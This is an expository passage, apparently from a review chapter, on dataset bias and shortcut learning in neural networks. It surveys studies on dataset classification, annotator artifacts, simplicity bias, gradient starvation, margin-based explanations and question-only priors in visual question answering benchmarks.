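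Shortcuts are only one cause of these drops. If a dataset contains only the rear ends of racing cars, no reasonable method will learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. Test sets also differ in difficulty. For pictures of people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 33.9 on the other datasets and 20.7 on its own, mainly because two of the others were very easy. The average drop for cars is still large, and Torralba and Efros observe that it would take a method from first place in the PASCAL competition to near the bottom.

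Researchers spent the next decade trying to fix this by collecting bigger and more varied datasets. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the dataset-naming game to see whether that had worked. They used YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million web images with text) and DataComp (a billion images with text from a public archive of the web). They trained a standard convolutional network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the correct dataset for 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

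The result held for other choices of datasets and network. Accuracy was above 62% for all 20 possible trios from six datasets, and above 80% for 16 of them. A network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% on the original trio. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged only 45.4%.

Memorisation can't explain an accuracy of 84.7% on new images, but Liu and He also ran a control. They drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone, so the sets had no real differences, and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images per set, the network could reach 100% training accuracy by memorising every image, but it scored only about 33% on new ones. With 100,000 images per set, training failed.

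This control is in effect a random split. The three sets were as alike as the training and test parts of an ordinary benchmark, and the network could not tell them apart. Two datasets meant to represent the visual world can therefore be easy to tell apart even though random parts of either one are practically indistinguishable. A random split of YFCC leaves whatever makes it unlike the rest of the world in both parts.

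### What the networks detect

Liu and He suspected that their networks might be using traces of file processing that people cannot see. To test this, they blurred the images, added noise, altered the colours or lowered the resolution in both training and testing. Accuracy fell to between 68.4% and 81.1%, still well above chance, and they concluded that such traces were not the main cause of the networks' accuracy.

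In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tried to find out what information lets a network identify which dataset an image came from. They replaced each image with a version that kept only some of its information and trained a new network on each version. A network trained on the unaltered images reached 82.0% accuracy, with shorter training than Liu and He had used.

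| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of the types of object | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by an AI model | 63.8% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The datasets differ in nearly everything Zeng and colleagues measured. YFCC is darker than the other two, which explains much of why average colour helps identify an image's source dataset. The researchers also trained a separate image generator on each dataset, and a network could identify the source dataset of the generated images 77.6% of the time. A dataset's bias can therefore pass into synthetic images, and from there into any model trained on them.

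Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute the emphasis on content. Networks usually need inputs of one size, so researchers resize every picture, which leaves traces that depend on its original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on the same three datasets, then gave them 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. When the researchers shrank all the real images to 112 pixels before enlarging them again, accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%.

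They then grouped the images by content, using features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, and without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets only 46.95% of the time. They take this as evidence that the datasets differ much less in content than the earlier papers suggested.

The textures do show that these networks respond to image size, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Shrinking an image removes real detail as well as traces of resizing, and Liu and He's network still scored 78.4% on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, though it had a hundred times as many training images. Grouping by content can also miss real differences. If all three datasets contain beaches, shoes and weddings in different proportions, the groups will match those subjects rather than the datasets. Image size also doesn't easily explain the 63.8% that Zeng and colleagues got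 from captions, which contain no pixels. The networks probably use both content and processing traces, and nobody has yet convincingly separated the two.

Medical images give an even more extreme result. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested whether a network could tell which collection a chest X-ray came from, using four public collections, three from the United States and one from Spain. They converted the files to a common format and size, cropped the images around the lungs, and covered the corners where machine marks usually appear. The network still named the right collection for 99.28% of the images, and for 98.96% when only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels were visible. Differences between patients may explain part of this accuracy. The original images also differed in size, so traces of resizing could have helped here too.

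Dack and Dai kept all images of each patient on the same side of the split. This stops a network from scoring well by recognising patients, but images from each hospital still appear in both the training and test sets. Exposing a bias requires splitting the data by its source, in this case the hospital.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Mansour and Heckel applied the game in 2024 to the text collections used to train large language models.

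### When the same people write the training and test items

In many language datasets, a few crowd workers write most of the examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied whether models learn these workers' habits, using MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

Models did better when the input included a code for the worker who had written the example. The code carries no information about the meaning of a sentence or question, so it can help only if workers differ in what they write or which labels they favour. Models could also recognise the most productive workers from their examples alone. When the researchers split the data so that no worker had written examples in both the training and test sets, models often did worse than on a random split. Part of a random-split score may therefore reflect familiarity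 with particular writers, and the researchers recommend having different people write the training and test sets.

This advice is easy to follow and probably deserves wider use, but it catches only habits that differ between workers. If most of them use "never" to write a contradiction, the word will predict the label in the new workers' items too. Similarly, as Ravuru and Srivastava point out, comparing datasets exposes a cue only if at least one dataset lacks it, which is unlikely when the builders gave their workers similar instructions.

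### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a stricter standard in *Competency Problems*. Understanding a sentence means combining its words, they argue, so in a task meant to test understanding no single word should give away any of the answer. For every word w and every label y, they require

P(y | w appears) = 1 / (number of labels).

They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Under this definition, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. That includes the correlation between "amazing" and a positive film review, because a reviewer can also write "amazing that anyone paid for this".

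The definition leads to a simple statistical test. Suppose there are two labels, and a word ought to appear equally often with each. An annotator thinks of examples at random but discards a share r of those in which the word appears with the negative label. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the positive label is 1/(2 − r). With r = 10%, this is 52.6% instead of 50%. The excess is about half a standard error if the word appears 100 times, which is too small to notice, but more than five standard errors if it appears 10,000 times.

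A larger dataset therefore makes a slight habit easier to detect, both for a researcher and for a model in training. Ravuru and Srivastava summarise the paper as showing that such correlations become more pronounced as datasets grow. In this example, though, the correlation stays the same size and only the evidence for it grows.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) questions whether correlation between single words and labels is the right thing to look for. Using a toy grammar, he shows that a word can correlate with the label even when changing the word would not change the label. For instance, a popular actor's name may appear mostly in good reviews, but replacing the name would not change the reviewer's opinion.

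A word can also pass the test and still matter. A dataset with equal numbers of the four reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" passes, because each word appears equally often with each label. Yet removing "not" always reverses the meaning, and a model that ignored the word would be wrong half the time. The test therefore doesn't show which words are irrelevant or which are dangerous. Eisenstein adds that almost every word in real text will correlate with the label to some degree, so people need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations threaten a model's reliability.

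Dataset builders have often tried to remove correlations by balancing, which means adding or deleting examples until a cue no longer predicts the answer, as in VQA v2, a dataset of questions about pictures. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing can't keep up with stronger models, which keep finding smaller correlations. Even after every single word is balanced, pairs of words can still predict the answer, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. Balancing longer combinations doesn't solve the problem either, because if no combination of words predicted the answer, the whole text wouldn't predict it, and a model would have nothing to learn.

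Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that balancing can remove knowledge a model ought to have. In stories, people open umbrellas mostly when it rains. To make rain useless for predicting whether a story is plausible, a dataset builder would need equal numbers of implausible stories about umbrellas in the rain and plausible ones about umbrellas under clear skies. A model trained on these stories would learn that rain has little to do with umbrellas, which is false. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest giving models richer context, letting them decline to answer, and relying less on large task-specific training sets.

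This objection applies mainly to training data. A balanced test set can still show whether a model performs well when the usual cue is missing, even if training on the same examples would lead the model to learn something false about the weather.

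## Why trained networks prefer the easier cue

In Colored MNIST, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so a network that followed colour was using the most accurate rule. Accuracy does not explain every shortcut, however. In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird alone always determines whether the label is "waterbird" or "landbird", yet networks trained by ERM still rely on the background. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, most of them based on how gradient descent lowers the loss.

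### Simplicity bias

Gradient descent usually finds simple classifiers before complicated ones, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. Researchers first valued it as a possible reason why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also keep a network from using good features.

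"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, with all positive examples on one side and all negative examples on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. Each example in one of the paper's datasets had one linear feature and 49 of these slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly.

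To see which features the networks used, the researchers replaced the values of some features with random ones unrelated to the label. The networks ranked positive above negative examples no better than chance when the linear feature was randomized, but still ranked them perfectly when all 49 slab features were. Networks trained on data without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slabs.

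The same thing happened with images made by stacking two pictures, either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and randomising the vehicles had practically no effect on their outputs. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

In another experiment, the linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the more complex features (now with seven bands) could predict all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored 94% to 95% on the i.i.d. test. A network that used the complex features would have scored higher, but none of the training settings the researchers tried produced one, so choosing models by test score could not have helped.

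These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on such data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They define the term and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The bias is probably less extreme in ordinary photographs, since experiments that retrain only a network's last layer show that it has often learned the core features anyway. But simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that it can hurt performance on some groups in balanced data simply because their examples are more complex for the model.

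### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains which feature a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the others later. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, attribute this to the logistic loss, the two-class form of the log loss. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the network's output. The *margin* m = y·f(x) is positive when the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient with respect to a weight w is

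∂ℓ/∂w = −sigmoid(−m) · ∂m/∂w, where sigmoid(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

The first factor is 0.5 at margin 0, about 0.047 at margin 3 and about 0.007 at margin 5. Suppose a network has used the background to bring every photograph to margin 5. The same factor scales the gradient for the weights that detect the animal's shape, so the signal for learning shape is about 75 times weaker than at the start. Longer training helps only slowly because margins grow roughly with the logarithm of training time. Going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5 did.

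The few examples on which the background misleads keep their full gradient. With 950 examples at margin 5 and 50 at margin −5, those 50 supply almost 90% of the remaining gradient. The network can then reduce the loss either by learning the animal's shape or by memorising the 50 photographs.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" and showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues later defined the term more formally, saying that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j. They proved that this happens when two coupled features differ in strength, assuming the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

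They also tested the idea with what they call *spectral decoupling*, a penalty on the square of the network's output that stops margins from growing without limit. In one test, the task was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Standard training reached 94.6% average accuracy but only 40.4% on the worst of the four groups defined by hair colour and gender. Adding the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%.

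On Colored MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on test data with the colours reversed. The network had still learned colour and followed it on blank coloured images, but shape outweighed colour when both were present. This result is weaker evidence for starvation, because colour was the better predictor in training. The researchers also tuned the settings on the reversed test data.

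### Statistical and geometric skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the easiest tasks on which ERM still relies on a spurious feature. In these tasks, a linear boundary on the core feature predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature matches the label only some of the time. A model that uses the spurious feature therefore can't be doing so because it is more accurate or simpler than the core feature.

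In their smallest example, the core feature equals the label, and the spurious feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label with probability p. As with the pooled Colored MNIST data, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the fraction of examples where its feature matches the label minus the fraction where it doesn't. For p = 0.9, this difference is 1 for the core feature and 0.8 for the spurious one.

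Later steps correct this very slowly. Under the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss, the spurious weight settles at ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 for p = 0.9. The core weight keeps growing, but only like the logarithm of training time. Halving the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*. In this tiny example, it causes no errors as long as the spurious feature keeps its original size, because the core weight stays larger. But the model can make errors if the feature becomes stronger, as when a background colour gets more vivid.

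To isolate the effect in real networks, they made two copies of the same images, adding a spurious feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, but networks trained on this set made more errors when the spurious feature changed. This held for a fully connected network on digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

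A *geometric skew* remains even after unlimited training. If a straight boundary can separate the training examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the *max-margin classifier*, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. This classifier also has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that larger training sets need larger weights, but did not explain why. Using the spurious feature for the majority and the core feature only for the few exceptions can therefore require smaller weights than using the core feature for every example.

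Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions with core features alone, divided by the size needed to fit the whole dataset that way. For a spurious feature coded as +1 or −1, an informal version of their theorem bounds its weight w:

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. As the correlation weakens, exceptions become more common, r approaches 1, and the upper bound forces w towards zero.

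### Margins and memorised noise

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the preference for large margins can give very poor results when the input also contains noise. (Cross-entropy is another name for the log loss.) They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input was a core feature that always equalled the label. Another was a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time but had ten times the scale. The other 298 were random noise.

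The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. When the researchers reversed the correlation, its accuracy was below 40%, although using the core feature alone would have given 100%. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the spurious feature matched the label and about 30% when it did not.

Because the spurious input is ten times larger, it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. It points the wrong way on about 100 training examples, which the model fits using their noise. Noise patterns with hundreds of inputs barely overlap, so fitting one example's noise has little effect on the rest. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the spurious feature than on the core one when the spurious feature's scale is large enough, there are enough noise inputs, and there are few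 enough exceptions.

A rule that uses only the core feature gives every example the same margin, and in this task, which has more examples than inputs, it is the only linear rule that does. The researchers therefore tested four losses that discourage margins from growing too large, including spectral decoupling. These losses raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to between 67.8% and 69.9% on a dataset of toxic online comments. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

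The two CelebA baselines, 40.4% and 72.8%, differ widely even though both nominally use the same training method. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could shift worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, and they suggest that large values of both limit margins. Spectral decoupling gained about 9 points over their better-tuned baseline, compared with 43 in the earlier paper. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but some of the original gain is probably due to a weak baseline.

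### Why larger networks can do worse

When a model performs poorly on a minority group, a common remedy is to give that group's examples more weight in the loss. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that this works for small networks but can fail for *overparameterised* ones, which are large enough to fit every training example. Under plain ERM, which weights all examples equally, worst-group error was high at every network size.

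"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" reports results for networks of different widths trained on CelebA, with the loss weighted so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wider networks made fewer errors on average, but once they fitted the training data perfectly, their worst-group error exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no overparameterised model did better than 42.4%.

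A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so relying on a shortcut would leave it with large errors on them, and they now carry a lot of weight. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the rest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models favour whichever solution requires less memorising.

Their simulation illustrates why this could favour the shortcut. It has 3,000 examples, and the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of them. The spurious features indicate that attribute almost perfectly, so a model that uses them has to memorise about 300 examples. The core features are much noisier. I calculate from the stated noise levels that the best rule using only the core features would get about 84% of examples right, leaving roughly 480 to memorise.

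As predicted, larger models in the simulation no longer did worse on the worst group when the researchers either balanced the groups or replaced the spurious features with noise.

Puli and colleagues' linear model had fewer parameters than examples and still fitted the exceptions through noise, so this failure does not require overparameterisation. They add that the max-margin account explains why giving minority examples more weight fails in large models. Once a model can separate all the examples, reweighting them leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, whereas removing majority examples can change it.

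### Predictivity and availability

These accounts define an "easy" feature differently, for example by a simple boundary, a high frequency or a large scale. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input.

Researchers generated data from two hidden features and embedded both in an input of 100 numbers. They could make a feature more available by increasing its scale, without changing how well it predicted the label. The statistically optimal classifier may also use the easier feature to some extent, so they measured how much more each trained model relied on it than that classifier did.

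When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in scale was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Deeper networks showed a stronger bias towards the more available feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

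Their theory covers a two-layer network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ increases with its predictivity. The value of μ is about 1.28 for a predictivity of 90%, 1.04 for 85% and 0.25 for 60%. A feature that is right 85% of the time therefore needs only about 1.24 times the scale to outweigh one that is right 90% of the time, while a feature that is right 60% of the time needs about five times the scale. The proof relies on several approximations, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to exact thresholds.

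In images, an object's size can act like the scale of a feature. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. A ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. On Waterbirds, the network relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds whose surroundings didn't match their usual habitat. Spatial frequency also affected which cues the networks used, and shortcuts based on frequency can complicate out-of-distribution tests.

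Linear models were nearly unbiased in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, while Puli and colleagues' linear model failed because of scale, probably because the data differed. In Hermann and colleagues' data the classes overlap, so logistic regression has a single best solution, and multiplying a feature by ten just divides its weight by ten. In Puli and colleagues' data, many boundaries separate the training examples perfectly, and scale affects which of them training selects.

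### Where the accounts disagree

Under each explanation, a strong cue can lower the training loss without the network learning the core feature well. The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers change the data or the loss.

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate majority examples | Statistical skew: more reliance on the spurious feature; max-margin: no change after unlimited training | More reliance (Nagarajan and colleagues) |
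| Make the core feature linear and perfectly predictive | Simplicity of the boundary: no reason to prefer the spurious feature; max-margin: reliance can persist | Reliance persists (Puli and colleagues) |
| Penalise large margins | Starvation and max-margin: less reliance | Worst-group accuracy rises but stays below the average (Pezeshki and colleagues) |
| Balance the groups | Memorisation: larger models stop doing worse | Confirmed in simulation (Sagawa and colleagues) |

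The margin penalty should help under either explanation, starvation or the max-margin preference, so its success does not show which is better. Puli and colleagues point out that the penalty works in their linear task even though an assumption behind the starvation theory fails there, which favours the max-margin explanation for that task.

Shah and colleagues' networks found a boundary much closer to the examples than one that used all 50 features would be. This looks like evidence against any preference for large margins, but Pezeshki and colleagues offer a way to reconcile it with the max-margin results. Those results concern distances in the network's internal representation, where the margin can be large even when it is small in the input.

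Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are not the only major cause. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes mathematically how very wide networks learn. In this description, the network's output splits into components, and under squared-error loss each component's error shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is the component's eigenvalue. A component with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn. In their linear model, components corresponding to large clusters of similar examples, such as waterbirds over water, have larger eigenvalues.

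Those components also keep more influence after training. In the simplest case, a cluster that makes up a share π of the data and is centred at distance 1 from the origin gets a weight of π/(σ² + π), where σ² is the average spread within clusters. With σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance nearly disappears. Lim and colleagues report that the preference can persist when a penalty controls the margins. However, the weights in this simple case minimise the average squared error for a linear model, so this part of the preference comes from the data and the model's limits as well as from the course of training.

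*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, relying somewhat on a spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training distribution, as relying on the background did for the animal photographs.

It is less clear how far these mechanisms explain shortcuts in large pretrained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Lim and colleagues extend their results only as far as a ResNet-18, and the experiments that isolated statistical skew and availability used fully connected and convolutional networks. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava showed that BERT and RoBERTa, two older pretrained transformers, rely on surface cues, but their tests did not identify which mechanism is responsible.

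Pretraining may change which cue is easiest. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode from the untrained network. A pretrained network already has learned features, so pretraining could make either the core feature or the spurious one more available. In Hermann and colleagues' own tests, networks pretrained on ImageNet were still sensitive to how available the background was.

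## Answering questions about images without looking

In visual question answering (VQA), a program receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color is the dog?", and must reply with a word or two. The first few words of the question often suggest the likely answer, and a network can learn that cue more easily than it can learn to find the dog. Researchers noticed this soon after the first large dataset appeared and tried to repair the data. When that proved insufficient, some attributed the problem to the random split.

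### Priors in the first dataset

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs. They asked crowd workers to stump a "smart robot" with questions that required the image. Ten other people answered each question. A program's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial marks if one or two did.

Many answers could be guessed from the question alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". A *dataset prior* is how often an answer is right given only part of the input, such as the first words of the question. Some priors arose because workers saw the picture before they wrote the question. For example, they asked whether there was a clock tower only when there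 was one. A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scores 87% on those questions.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a *blind model*, which was given the questions but not the photographs. It scored 48.21%, about four-fifths of the 60.36% scored by MCB, a network that was given both and won the 2016 VQA challenge.

Multiple-choice questions have a further weakness, because the options alone can reveal the answer. *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines* (2016) trained a model on only the answer options of Visual7W, a dataset with four options per question. Without seeing the question or the picture, the model chose correctly 52.9% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. People had written the wrong options for each question, and these evidently differed in recognizable ways from the right ones.

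### Two photographs for every question

If the same question is paired with two images that have different answers, a model that sees only the question can get at most one of them right. *Yin and Yang* (2015) applied this idea to clipart scenes, which workers edited until the answer to a yes/no question changed. Photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has nearly twice as many image-question pairs as the original.

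Workers could not find a second picture for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object was so small in the first picture that the similar pictures did not include it, and sometimes a different answer required a rare picture, such as one of a banana that wasn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the second picture had the same answer as the first.

Balancing weakened the priors. The entropy of the answers within each question type, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average. A blind model trained and tested on the new data scored 43.01%, and MCB scored 59.14%, so the advantage of using the image grew from 12 points to 16.

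Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that the priors that remained after balancing were still similar in the training and test sets, because the same procedure had produced both. A program that gave the most common training answer for each question type still scored 64.42% on yes/no questions, down from 71.31% before balancing.

### A split that separates the answers

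Agrawal, Batra and colleagues traced the problem to the "fundamentally problematic nature of IID train-test splits in the presence of strong priors", so they split the same questions differently to create VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They first grouped questions that share both an answer and a type, defined by the question's first few words. For example, "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" is grouped with "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white", but the same dog question with the answer "black" goes into another group. They then assigned each whole group to either training or testing, so no combination of question type and answer occurs in both.

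To avoid testing models on words they had never seen, the splitting procedure assigned groups one at a time. Whenever it placed a group in the test set, it added to the training set the unassigned group that covered the most test words still missing from training. It stopped when the test set held about a third of the data. In the version built from the original dataset, 98% of the content words in test questions also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95% of the test answers.

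The training set uses about 118,000 photographs and the test set about 87,000, from a pool of only 123,000, so many must appear in both. The sets differ mainly in how often each answer occurs. For questions about sport, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing.

Agrawal and colleagues trained existing models from scratch on each split.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
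|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer per question type | 35.13 | 8.39 | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only (blind) | 48.23 | 20.16 | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| Simple model with image | 54.40 | 23.51 | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| NMN | 54.83 | 29.64 | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| SAN | 55.86 | 26.88 | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB, 2016 challenge winner | 60.97 | 34.39 | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The score in the first row should fall to zero under the new split, and it stays above zero only because people sometimes disagree about an answer. On the first version of the data, the blind model lost 28 points and the challenge winner lost 27. The winner's lead over the blind model was about 13 points on the old split and 14 on the new one. Apparently, seeing the picture helped about as much as before, and most of the accuracy the winner lost had come from the priors.

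The new split also changed which model scored higher. SAN uses the question to pick out relevant regions of the image, while NMN assembles a network from small modules according to the grammar of the question. SAN beats NMN by one point on the original split but trails it by almost three points on VQA-CP. The original test has over 120,000 questions, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain SAN's lead there, although another training seed might have changed it.

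Agrawal and colleagues then built GVQA, a model that recognises what is in the image separately from predicting the type of answer needed. It scored 39.23% on VQA-CP v1, 12 points above SAN, the model it was based on. On the original split it scored 51.12%, almost five points below SAN, so a leaderboard based on that split would have ranked it as the worse model. The gain on VQA-CP came almost entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 35.34% to 64.72%. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, GVQA and SAN scored almost the same, so the new design probably did not improve image recognition.

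VQA-CP is a harsh test because its split often reverses the most common answer between training and testing. MCB scored only 37.96% on yes/no questions, worse than random guessing. For questions that begin "Is there a", the usual answer is "no" in training and "yes" in testing, and every model lost about 70 points on them. As with the reversed backgrounds in the animal photographs, even a model that relied on the usual training answer only when a picture was unclear would lose points. The reversal was also so regular that methods could easily exploit it, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that most later methods did.

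### Training on the test set

Current systems combine an image encoder with a large language model trained on much of the web, and developers usually test them on benchmarks that have no training set. The standard check is to give such a system the questions without the images. This measures what the system can already answer without looking, but the benchmark may also contain patterns that a model would learn if it were trained on similar questions.

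Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, look for those patterns directly. They randomly divide the benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only language model (Qwen2-7B) on the questions, options and answers in four parts, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is answered by a model that did not train on it. The difference from the model's score before this training shows how much it learned from patterns in the benchmark. As in Ravuru and Srivastava's search for word cues, a high held-out score indicates a flaw in the benchmark.

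| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

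The two benchmarks with large gains generate their questions from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", which was also the dominant number in the first VQA dataset a decade earlier. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one. An ordinary blind test, without training, would have missed much of this. The untrained model scored 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, close to its score on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

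These patterns can help a model that has never seen the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions, which they generated by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other rooms. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points when it was tested with the video and by 18.8 points when it was tested without it. Someone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

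To reduce the bias, they wrote filters by hand for each question type and removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, mainly those whose answers were easy to predict from answer statistics. The trained video model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the advantage at 12.4, so the improvement depended on which questions they removed. On the filtered set, training still raised the blind score by 11.7 points, so the filters removed only part of the bias. The filters also changed the mix of questions, deleting 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

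### Knowledge that needs no picture

A high blind score can be hard to interpret, as MMMU illustrates. Training on its questions barely improved the small model's score (the gain was 5.4 points when counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities). Yet GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining. They also found that blind scores rise with the size of the language model on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench.

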